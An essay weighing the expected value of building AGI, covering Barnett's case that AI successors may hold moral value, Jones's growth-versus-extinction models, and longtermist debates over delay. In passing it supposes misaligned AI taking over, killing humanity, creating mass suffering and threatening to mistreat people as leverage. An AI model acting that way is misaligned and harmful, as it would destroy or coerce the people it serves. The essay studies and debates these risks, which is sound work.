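Some people find it consoling that AIs would still exist if they killed everyone. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed us all, since humans also succeeded earlier species. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him and reply to this view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

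Matthew Barnett has developed the most careful argument for taking AI successors seriously, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), and again in 2025. It addresses total utilitarians, who want there to be as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is. The argument goes like this:

1. The usual case for delaying AI is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value, while a delay would only postpone it a little.
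2. That would be true of an asteroid that wiped out all complex life. But AIs that replaced us would probably build a civilization of their own.
3. If welfare counts equally wherever it occurs, it makes no difference whether the minds in that civilization are human or artificial.
4. We have no good reason to expect an AI civilization to contain less welfare than a human one.
5. The clear loss from a takeover is therefore the lives of the people who exist at the time. Barnett thinks this would be terrible, but not far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

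He concludes that alignment research is plausibly close to neutral for a total utilitarian, though still valuable for people alive today. He also thinks many supporters of delay care about the human species for its own sake and mistake this for an impartial concern about welfare.

Most critics reject step 4. Barnett's first argument for it is that AIs are likely to be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice from such a simple starting point, it probably isn't a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that a computer could do. But octopuses and humans both evolved as animals with bodies to protect, and a superintelligence could redesign itself to leave out anything it didn't need, which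 might include consciousness. In a parable by Soares, an AI that has long since replaced itself with unfeeling machinery fills the galaxies with elaborate "puppet shows" that nobody is there to watch.

Barnett's second argument is that humans set a low bar for AIs to match. Few of us are total utilitarians, and we breed huge numbers of animals for food. Most people would rather leave nature alone than use the land for computers that could run vast numbers of happy minds. He expects AIs that learn from human writing to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable, so they might do no worse than us. He also thinks economic efficiency would mostly determine whether the AIs in use are conscious, regardless of whether humans or AIs are in control.

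A commenter on Barnett's 2024 essay disagreed with that last point and expected most future beings to exist for reasons other than economic production. If so, it matters a great deal whether anyone in power wants good lives to exist. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, doubting that an AI with goals we don't value would produce much that we do value by accident. This seems to me the best reply to Barnett, since a civilization that sets out to create good lives could contain vastly more of them than one that creates them as a side effect.

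In 2018, Christiano held a position between Barnett's and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. He rejected the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. People who find this idea attractive are thinking of AIs as children, he wrote, but it is just as accurate to think of them as corporations, and an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximizing its profits. Yet he thought that some unaligned AIs could be good successors. In his thought experiment, we simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then give that civilization control of the real world. Nobody would have designed it to share our values, but it might deserve the future about as much as we do. Even so, he strongly preferred an aligned AGI, because people who still had control could decide later to hand it over but couldn't reverse a takeover.

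Barnett and his critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. One critic told him that equating the value of an AI civilization with that of ours is a very strong claim, and that he couldn't shift the burden by calling doubters speciesist. Barnett replied that an AI civilization could be far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgement until we know more. But anyone calculating severity has to assign an AI civilization some expected value, and uncertainty doesn't automatically make that value equal to a human future's. Suppose an AI civilization has a 50% chance of being worthless and a 50% chance of being as good as ours. Its expected value is half that of a human future, so a takeover would still destroy half the future's expected value. At those odds, the two would be equal only if the good case were twice as good as a human future. That is possible,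 but it needs evidence as much as the critics' claim does.

If AI successors have no value at all, a takeover could be even worse than an ordinary extinction. A nuclear war that killed everyone would not affect the rest of the universe, but an expanding AI might use up the resources of other stars and prevent alien civilizations from arising, or destroy those that already exist, as the AI in Soares's parable does.

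### Outcomes worse than extinction

A misaligned AI might also create suffering on an enormous scale, even if only through indifference. Animals probably evolved pain because it is useful for guiding behaviour. If pain were also an efficient way to guide artificial workers, an indifferent AI might create vast numbers of workers that feel pain. How likely this is depends on which kinds of program can suffer, which nobody knows. Greenblatt mentions another possibility, in which an AI threatens to mistreat people to pressure somebody who cares about them. He considers this unlikely but thinks it would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

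A near miss in alignment is dangerous because an AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way has a reason to keep them around, whereas one that cares nothing for them has no particular reason to. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, and so makes everyone repeat the same "best" day forever. They also imagine one that fills people's world with cruelty by giving them whatever they seem to want, including revenge. An AI that learned its values from human writing might care about Hell as much as Heaven if it had no bias towards the things we speak fondly of.

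They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and they give a good reason to doubt the cases where the AI lacks only one value. Engineers skilled enough to instil all the others could almost certainly stop the AI from acting before they had finished. Greenblatt adds that goals distorted by training would probably lead to futures much less bad than deliberately maximized suffering. A future that endlessly repeats one good day might not be worse than extinction.

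Still, outcomes involving vast suffering could matter more than all the others, because there is no obvious limit to how bad they could get. The loss from extinction is limited to everything good that we would otherwise have had, while suffering could last for billions of years and involve far more victims than have ever lived. A 1% chance of an outcome 100 times as bad as extinction adds as much to average severity as certain extinction would.

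### Turning the outcomes into one number

Suppose an AGI is misaligned, and someone assigns the following probabilities and values to what happens next. The numbers are only illustrative and use the same scale as before, with a payoff of 10 and extinction with nothing of value afterwards at −100.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution to severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting harm without a takeover | 40% | −5 | 2 |
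| Loss of control, most people alive | 25% | −20 | 5 |
| Takeover with mass death | 15% | −60 | 9 |
| Extinction, valuable AI civilization | 5% | −80 | 4 |
| Extinction, nothing of value | 14% | −100 | 14 |
| Suffering worse than extinction | 1% | −10,000 | 100 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **134** |

Severity is 134, which is worse than certain extinction, even though this person thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity survives without suffering of that kind. The break-even risk is 10/144, or about 7%. Three quarters of the severity comes from the bottom row. If we move its 1% to the row above, severity falls to 35 and the break-even risk rises to 22%. Doubling the probability of extinction with nothing of value, and taking the added probability from the mildest outcome, raises severity only to about 147.

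The severity estimate depends as much on the −10,000 as on the 1%. Someone who thinks that no future could be more than twice as bad as extinction would replace the −10,000 with −200 and get a severity of 36. The estimate therefore depends mostly on two guesses that nobody can check, and whether to act on them at all is a question about how to decide without reliable probabilities.

Alignment research might change the severity of misalignment as well as its probability, p, by making near misses a larger share of failures. Suppose it halves p from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of terrible suffering given misalignment from 1% to 3%. If those 2 percentage points come out of the chance of extinction with nothing of value, severity rises from 134 to 332. The expected value of building AGI then falls from 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 134, or about −19, to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 332, or about −24, even though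 misalignment is half as likely.

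## How much an aligned system is worth when survival is at stake

People who want AGI soon usually point to faster economic growth, cures that lengthen life, and protection from other catastrophes. Because the payoff is A − S, a benefit counts only to the extent that people wouldn't get it without AGI. How much risk a benefit can justify also depends on how much it would improve people's lives, and growth would improve them surprisingly little.

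### How much growth to expect

Long-run forecasts of growth from AI range from negligible to unbounded, according to the review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026). At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add between 0.93% and 1.56% to GDP over ten years. His estimate covers near-term adoption of AI, so it is weak evidence about a system that could do nearly all intellectual work.

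In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) takes full automation seriously and still expects the gains to come slowly. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. Jones explains this by "weak links". Most production requires many tasks, and the ones that are hardest to improve limit total output. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. In one of his illustrative calculations, reported in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), GDP rises by 19% if AI replaces all cognitive labour.

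Jones thinks growth could rise above 2% a year as new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more new ideas, and the weak links disappear one at a time. In simulations he presented in May 2026, growth passes 13% a year before 2055 if every task improves as quickly as computing has. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth takes far longer to accelerate. So the 10% growth in his best-known model of AI risk is optimistic but not absurd.

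### Trading growth against extinction

That model comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. While the AI runs, each person's consumption grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that the AI kills everyone. Switching it off stops both the growth and the danger. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so the only decision is how large T should be.

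One more year raises everyone's consumption by g. It also brings a chance δ of losing everyone's life, whose value per year we can measure in years of consumption and call v. The gain and the loss affect the same people for the same length of time, so the size of the population and the discount on the future cancel out. People should therefore keep running the AI as long as δ × v is less than g, and switch it off when

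v = g / δ.

American regulators value the life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million. Spread over the roughly 40 years that person has left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000, so v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, starts at 6. Suppose the AI gives 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Using it for the first year is worthwhile, because it adds 10% to consumption and the risk is equivalent to losing 6%. At a 2% yearly risk the equivalent loss is 12%, and people should never switch it on.

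At the lower risk, they should eventually switch it off, because v rises as people get richer. They have more to lose by dying, and another dollar does less for them. How quickly v rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. If γ is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if γ is 3, to an eighth. Economists call the first case log utility, because wellbeing then rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount.

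With log utility, v equals 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. For v to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

| Yearly risk | γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
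| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | none | 0% |

With log utility, the answer is extremely sensitive to the yearly risk. At 1.5%, a value Jones doesn't use, the same formula implies that people should stop after about seven years, having run a total risk of about 10%, and above 1.67% it implies that they should never start. Nobody can estimate the danger of a future AI to within half a percentage point a year, and Jones calls his own two values "completely made up". With γ at 2 or 3, the answer is more stable, since people should run the AI for a few years at most.

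Poorer people should accept more risk in this model because extra consumption benefits them more. With γ at 2, v is only 2.5 for someone with half the average American's consumption. Even at a 2% yearly risk, they would run the AI for over five years and accept a total risk of about 10%, while the average American would accept none. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Firms have another reason to proceed in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2026 model, where a large enough market leads them to race even when achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

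### Why infinite wealth adds so little

Jones considers a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite. With log utility, wellbeing has no upper limit, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to reach the singularity. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and economists often assume a γ above 1 instead.

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. With γ at 2 and v at 6, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's average American and being dead is worth 0. A year is therefore worth 6 to the average American today. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and the value approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Wealth can add at most 1, while extinction takes away 6, so the break-even formula gives an extinction risk of 1/7, or about 14%.

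Even that is too high, because people would get partway to the ceiling without AI. If ordinary growth continues at 2% a year, the figure in Jones's fuller model is half as large, at 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year, which makes people very rich within a few decades, justifies a risk of 4.9%, and infinite growth raises that by only about two percentage points.

The ceiling is a strong assumption about what humans want, and it applies when the AI doesn't affect how many people exist. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* asks whether wealth would lose its value in the same way for digital people who could copy and modify themselves. If it wouldn't, or if creating more happy people counts as a benefit, the payoff could grow without limit. But extinction would then also destroy far more, so the acceptable risk wouldn't necessarily rise.

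### What longer lives change

In his fuller model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at launch. People either adopt the AI permanently or do without it, and he calculates the highest risk at which adopting it is still worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and mortality is 1% a year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, mortality either stays the same or falls to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. He discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births.

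| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving mortality makes far more difference than infinite wealth does, except when utility is close to logarithmic. The ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply to extra years, because a second century of life at today's standard of living is worth about as much per year as the first. Jones says that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. After discounting, halving mortality makes a life worth about a third more, so people break even at an extinction risk of about a quarter, which accounts for most of the 29%.

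Bostrom's 97% comes from the same effect taken much further. Anyone who values later years less than earlier ones should lower both results.

Jones also tests what happens if people discount the future less. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, this lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. The increase occurs partly because he holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He uses a simpler example to show that the effect doesn't depend on this growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who wants to maximize total welfare would accept a risk of up to 50%.

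These results treat a death from AI the same as a death from cancer. The two may be equivalent for one person, but Jones concedes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Those people should accept less risk than his table suggests. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that the models also assume a misaligned AI would harm people. Jones's cut-offs, like Bostrom's 97%, are limits on the chance of extinction rather than on p.

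### Getting the benefits without AGI

Much of the case for AGI is that it could lengthen people's lives, so the case is weaker if they could live longer some other way. Researchers already use AI well short of AGI to predict protein structures and look for new drugs. Bostrom acknowledges that such systems, or medical research without AI, might produce a breakthrough against ageing, and that this could make the best launch date considerably later. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which is a serious gap in a case for AGI that depends on people dying without it.

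Jones's model shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI would bring 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200, and γ is 2. The first row of the table is Jones's, and the other rows change only what medicine achieves without AGI.

| Life expectancy without AGI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 29% |
| 133 years | 18% |
| 200 years | 4.3% |

In the last row AGI doesn't lengthen life, so growth has to justify the whole risk, and people who expect to live for 200 years also have more to lose. The acceptable risk also falls if narrower AI can supply some of the growth. If AGI brings 10% growth and no medical benefit, narrower AI that raised growth to 5% would reduce the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 1.7%. Even ordinary growth affects how long it is best to run the AI in Jones's simpler model, which assumes that consumption stays constant once the AI is off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth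 vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, assumes 2% growth after that point instead. For a person with nearly log utility, this reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 in one of its cases.

How much medicine could achieve without AGI is an open question, and Jones's account of weak links gives some support to each side. He writes that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AGI could make those decisions too, so it might remove a bottleneck that narrower tools leave in place. But clinical trials take years whether a person or a machine proposed the drug, and an AGI wouldn't necessarily shorten them by much. I suspect that narrower AI could deliver a good part of the next few decades' medical progress, but that AGI would help more with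 the much harder problem of stopping ageing altogether.

Protection from other catastrophes is harder to assess, but even a small reduction in danger could be worth a lot, because it works like a fall in mortality. If Jones's status quo included a 0.1% yearly chance that a war or pandemic kills everyone, and AGI would remove that chance, the acceptable risk from AGI would roughly double, from 4.9% to 9.6%, with γ at 2 and 10% growth. In work that Jones cites, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious danger but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. If so, it might be best to grow faster and get through that period sooner.

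This benefit is also the least certain of the three. Vaccines and better disease monitoring would protect people from pandemics, and neither obviously requires AGI. An aligned AGI might also create new dangers, because it would do what its users wanted. Jones gives the example of someone using a future chatbot to design a virus that is more lethal than Ebola and takes three months to cause symptoms. An AGI that prevented such attacks would often be protecting people from a threat that AI had made worse, so only the net reduction in danger should count toward the payoff.

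### Who would receive the payoff

In Jones's calculations, everyone gets the same share, but an AGI aligned with its owners might give most people little or nothing. More than 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders said in a joint statement that AI could bring "major gains in living standards" but also "large-scale job displacement", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring ‘Large-Scale Job Displacement’*.

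The break-even risk depends heavily on how the gains are shared when extra money quickly loses its value. Suppose that everyone starts with the average American's consumption, that γ is 2, and that AGI raises average consumption tenfold. If everyone shares equally, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6.9 on the earlier scale, and the break-even risk is 0.9/6.9, or 13%. If a fixed 1% of people receive all of the gains, each of them consumes 901 times as much as before, but the value of a year of their life rises by less than 1. The average rise across the population is about 0.01, so the break-even risk falls to less than 0.2%.

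Sharing a little would repair most of the damage. If governments taxed a tenth of the gains and divided the money equally, the average gain would be nearly 0.5, more than half of what equal shares would provide. Jones argues that if AI changes everything, there will be an enormous amount to redistribute, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. It is less clear whether they would keep doing so, because people who lose their jobs may also lose political influence. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety and the future of work, also raises this danger. Owners of AGI who didn't need workers or customers might have little reason to share. If they used AGI to take power and left everyone else worse off than now, the payoff for most people would be negative.

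O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think redistribution alone would not solve this problem. They argue that developing advanced AI in an economy organized around growth is likely to increase social, environmental and existential risks. They would treat AI as a commons and favour tools that increase people's autonomy rather than AI that acts for itself. Their proposal would give up some growth, which is a small loss for people who are already rich if γ is 2 or more. The loss would be much larger if the proposal also delayed cures or kept poor countries poor.

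### The largest payoffs come with the largest dangers

So far the payoff and the risk have varied independently. Jones thinks they are correlated, because an AI that could raise growth to 10% a year would have to be extraordinarily capable, and an AI that capable is also the most likely to be able to kill everyone. An AI too weak to threaten humanity would probably bring benefits that are more ordinary. Jones put it more tentatively to SIEPR: "Maybe those two things go together."

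This correlation makes building AGI a worse bet than separate averages suggest. Suppose somebody thinks there is an even chance that AGI turns out to be either disappointing or transformative. A disappointing system adds nothing and endangers nobody, so it is worth 0. A transformative one has a payoff of 20 and a 17% chance of being misaligned, with a severity of 100, so it is worth 0.83 × 20 − 0.17 × 100, or −0.4. The expected value of building is therefore −0.2. Averaging separately gives a payoff of 10 and a risk of 8.5%, just below the 9% break-even risk for those values, so the formula shows an expected gain of 0.65. It shows a gain because it ignores the fact that the large payoff is possible only when the danger is also large.

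Supporters of AGI who cite its enormous benefits should therefore use the risk estimate they would give for a system powerful enough to produce those benefits. Sceptics, likewise, can't easily combine a forecast of modest growth with a high estimate of the danger. In Jones's simpler model, an AI that is twice as powerful and twice as dangerous doesn't justify a higher total risk. If growth doubles to 20% and the yearly risk doubles to 2%, g/δ is still 10, and people with log utility should run the AI for 20 years instead of 40, with the same 55-fold gain and 33% chance of extinction.

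The dangers of AI may also arrive before its benefits. Weak links slow down the benefits, because nearly every task in a long chain has to improve before output rises much, but they may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can be enough. Jones gives the example of an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A misaligned system with the same skill could do this on its own. In his fuller model with γ at 2, if the risk comes at launch but the benefits begin only 20 years later, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to 21% when the benefits include longer lives, and from 4.9% to about 2.3% when they come from growth alone.

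The correlation need not hold. Alignment research could make a powerful system safer without making it less useful, and a badly designed system could be dangerous without being very useful. This is a reason to fund work to weaken the correlation.

### What a lower risk is worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much of our income we should spend on making it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In response, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity, although Jones doubts that this was the ideal amount. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

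In the model, which doesn't count future generations, people choose how much to spend each year before a single moment of danger, ten years away in the baseline case. The risk is 1% if they spend nothing, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the part that money can affect. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then runs the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. The best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

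These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's own values, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model compares ten years of spending with the loss of a single year's consumption. If all ten years counted, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy at most 62 cents' worth of safety, so it would be best to spend nothing. With the same correction, spending 15.8% is optimal if the initial risk is 10% rather than 1%. The argument for spending that much therefore still works for people who think the danger is as high as Hubinger does, but not for those who put it at 1%, unless safety research is more effective than Jones assumes or they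 also care about future generations.

In his May 2026 talk, Jones gave a more modest figure, saying it was easy to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of US GDP, on safety. He suggested governments could tax the chips that run AI to pay for it, because AI companies don't bear the risks they impose on everyone else.

A newer model measures how much computing power safety requires, rather than how much money. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) describes a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and making them safer. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. One policy puts all computing power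 into safety research first and then follows the original development path. Because the company has more computing power by then, development needs a smaller share and the rest can go to safety. Even if safety research is much less productive than the scenario's central assumption, the policy cuts the risk to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

Gan doesn't weigh that loss against the risk, but the comparison is easy at these odds. If the delay reduces the payoff by 13%, a payoff of 10 becomes 8.7. Even if a misaligned outcome were no worse than the status quo, going at full speed would be worth 0.25 × 10, or 2.5, and going slowly would be worth 0.92 × 8.7, or about 8. Losing the payoff to misalignment is enough to justify this much caution, without counting any further harm. The result depends on a guess about how much risk safety research removes, which Gan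 notes nobody has measured.

### Surviving and flourishing

Success in these models means that people survive and get richer or live longer. But *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that a social objective of that kind "leaves much of the content of a good post-AGI life unspecified". In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill makes the stronger claim that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still lose most of what it might have achieved.

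MacAskill separates the chance of surviving this century from how good the future will be if we do. For illustration, he assumes an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making sure that a surviving civilization reached the best future would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

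The 10% seems low for a world of peace and plenty. In an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They argue that even such a world could have a serious moral flaw that its people didn't notice, just as most past societies accepted slavery or the subjugation of women. They suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many factors, so that a low score on any one makes the total low. Even five factors at 70% each give only 17% of the possible value.

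The payoff from AGI would be immense if AGI were the way to reach a near-best future, so this argument doesn't show that the payoff is small. On their view, we should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that it might still be wrong to take such a gamble on behalf of other people.

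Caution can help by increasing the payoff from an aligned system as well as by lowering p, the probability of misalignment. If the payoff is 10, the severity of misalignment is 100 and p is 5%, building is worth 4.5. Removing the risk completely would raise that to 10, while keeping the risk but increasing the payoff to 16 would raise it to 10.2. A delay could therefore be worthwhile even if it did nothing for alignment, for example if it gave governments time to stop a small group from using AGI to take power, or led to better decisions about how to treat digital minds.

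MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view, because it is unclear whether anyone today can do much to improve a distant future. A participant in a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns that the framing makes a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sound barren, when it could still be better than anything people have ever known. Somebody who cares only about people alive today might be satisfied with such a future, because for them common-sense utopia already provides nearly everything AGI could offer, and most of MacAskill's missing 90% would belong to people who don't yet exist.

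## People alive now or all future people

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about when to launch AGI if they disagree about whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, as used here, a choice is good or bad because of its effects on people who already exist. Curing a sick child, for example, is good because the child lives longer. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people also count. If a couple has a child who lives happily, that life counts as a benefit, even though nobody would have missed out if the couple had stayed childless.

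Someone can leave out future people for reasons other than callousness. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains that almost any decision that affects the long-term future also changes who comes into existence, if only because different sperm fertilize different eggs. Someone born after an early launch of AGI can't complain that a delay would have been better for them, because with a delay they would never have existed.

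To see how much the choice of view matters, suppose an AGI launched today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of further work lowers that chance by a tenth. As in Bostrom's 2026 paper, people have an average of 40 years left without AGI and 1,400 after a successful launch, with a constant yearly risk of death while they wait. For the impersonal view, suppose also that nothing of value follows if the launch goes wrong, and that no other catastrophe ends humanity first.

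| Launch | Chance that AGI kills everyone | Life expectancy of people alive today | Expected share of the future's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| In 11 years | 6.3% | 1,006 years | 93.7% |
| In 40 years | 0.3% | 539 years | 99.7% |

Launching now is the best of these three dates for people alive today, because 63% of them would die during a 40-year wait, but it is the worst for the future as a whole.

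### What a delay costs in a very long future

*Astronomical Waste* begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars. If an advanced civilization could support ten billion people around each star, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If it ran human minds on computers instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

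Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though any delay loses some of the future's value. Galaxies last for billions of years, and realistic policies would delay technology by decades at most, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would lose. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

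Suppose the future would last a billion years and each year would be equally good. Going ahead now with a 99% chance of survival gives 990 million expected years (0.99 × 1 billion). Waiting until survival is certain gives 1 billion years minus the delay, so the two options are equal if the delay is 10 million years. With a future of five billion years, the break-even delay is 50 million years. The 40-year wait in the table uses up 0.000004% of a billion-year future and increases the chance of having that future by almost 20 percentage points.

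Bostrom writes mainly for utilitarians, but he points out that his conclusion also holds for anyone who accepts that a significant part of what matters adds up across people, so that one person's happiness counts just as much when many others are happy.

They also have to care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Bostrom says his conclusion can survive "some degree" of discounting, but it can survive only a tiny amount. At 1% a year, the rate in Jones's fuller model, even an endless future is worth only 100 undiscounted years, and a percentage point of safety is worth about one year's delay. At a ten-thousandth of that rate, the same percentage point is worth a delay of about 10,000 years.

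### If waiting means never

On the impersonal view, a delay does little harm only if people can still build AGI afterwards or reach an equally good future without it. A permanent ban on AGI could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived.

The impersonal view can recommend a very long wait before building AGI, yet accept an enormous extinction risk if the only alternative is never building it. If a successful future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0, and humanity has a 30% chance of reaching that future without AGI, then the status quo is worth 0.3 and the break-even extinction risk is 70%. If humanity has no chance without AGI, building it is better than a permanent ban unless extinction is certain.

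*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar result by considering other causes of extinction, such as war and engineered diseases. If their combined yearly risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct without AGI, so launching even a very dangerous system is better than never launching one. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the model's example, waiting ten years reduces humanity's chance of survival by about 1%. A percentage point of extra safety is then worth a delay of only about ten years, rather than Bostrom's 10 million.

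A pause meant to be temporary might also become permanent, as Bostrom warned in 2026. Suppose a pause would cut the extinction risk from 10% to 5% but has a 10% chance of never ending. If a world without AGI would lose all of the future's value, the pause has a 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, chance of success, compared with 90% for going ahead. If such a world could still achieve half the future's value, the pause would preserve 90.5% of the future's value in expectation, barely more than going ahead. Anyone who favours a pause for the sake of future generations therefore needs a plan for ending it. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he thinks humanity is quite unlikely to give up superintelligence forever. If he is right, this objection to a pause is much weaker.

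### The case for counting mainly people alive today

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* doesn't apply to AI. He starts with how poorly anyone can predict the distant future. Experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, and nobody would accept a devastating war based on a calculation that it would pay off over the next billion years. He thinks we should likewise judge AI policy mainly by effects we can foresee.

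He returns to his claim that AIs would probably build their own civilization if they killed us, an outcome he now calls a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks we should weigh the deaths of the eight billion people alive today against the lives that AI could save, and that astronomical numbers of future lives don't settle the comparison.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Counting deaths gives the same answers. A ten-point reduction would prevent 800 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die of other causes in a year. A one-point reduction would prevent 80 million, while about 620 million people die of other causes in a decade (Barnett says "nearly a billion"). At these rates, a delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year to prevent more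 deaths than occur during it.

That calculation assumes that AGI would prevent every death from the day of its launch. If it prevented half of them, a delay would have to gain only 0.4 points a year. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, noted that a new drug takes at least about seven years to win approval, and that many people ignore the health advice they already have. He added that Barnett can't say he doesn't know the long-term harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. This objection is partly fair, but the effects of better medicine over a few decades are much easier to predict than the state of the galaxy in a billion years.

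David Denkenberger objected that the deaths of living people are the main issue only if a future run by AIs would be almost exactly as good as one run by humans. If the two differ in value by even one part in a billion, the difference outweighs everything that happens this century. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, since humans could lose control later anyway. Prevention would then gain only a short period of human control and have little effect on the far future. Denkenberger replied that Barnett would have to be virtually certain of this. Even if humans have a 99% chance of losing control eventually, the remaining 1% chance of a billion-year future is worth ten million years on average.

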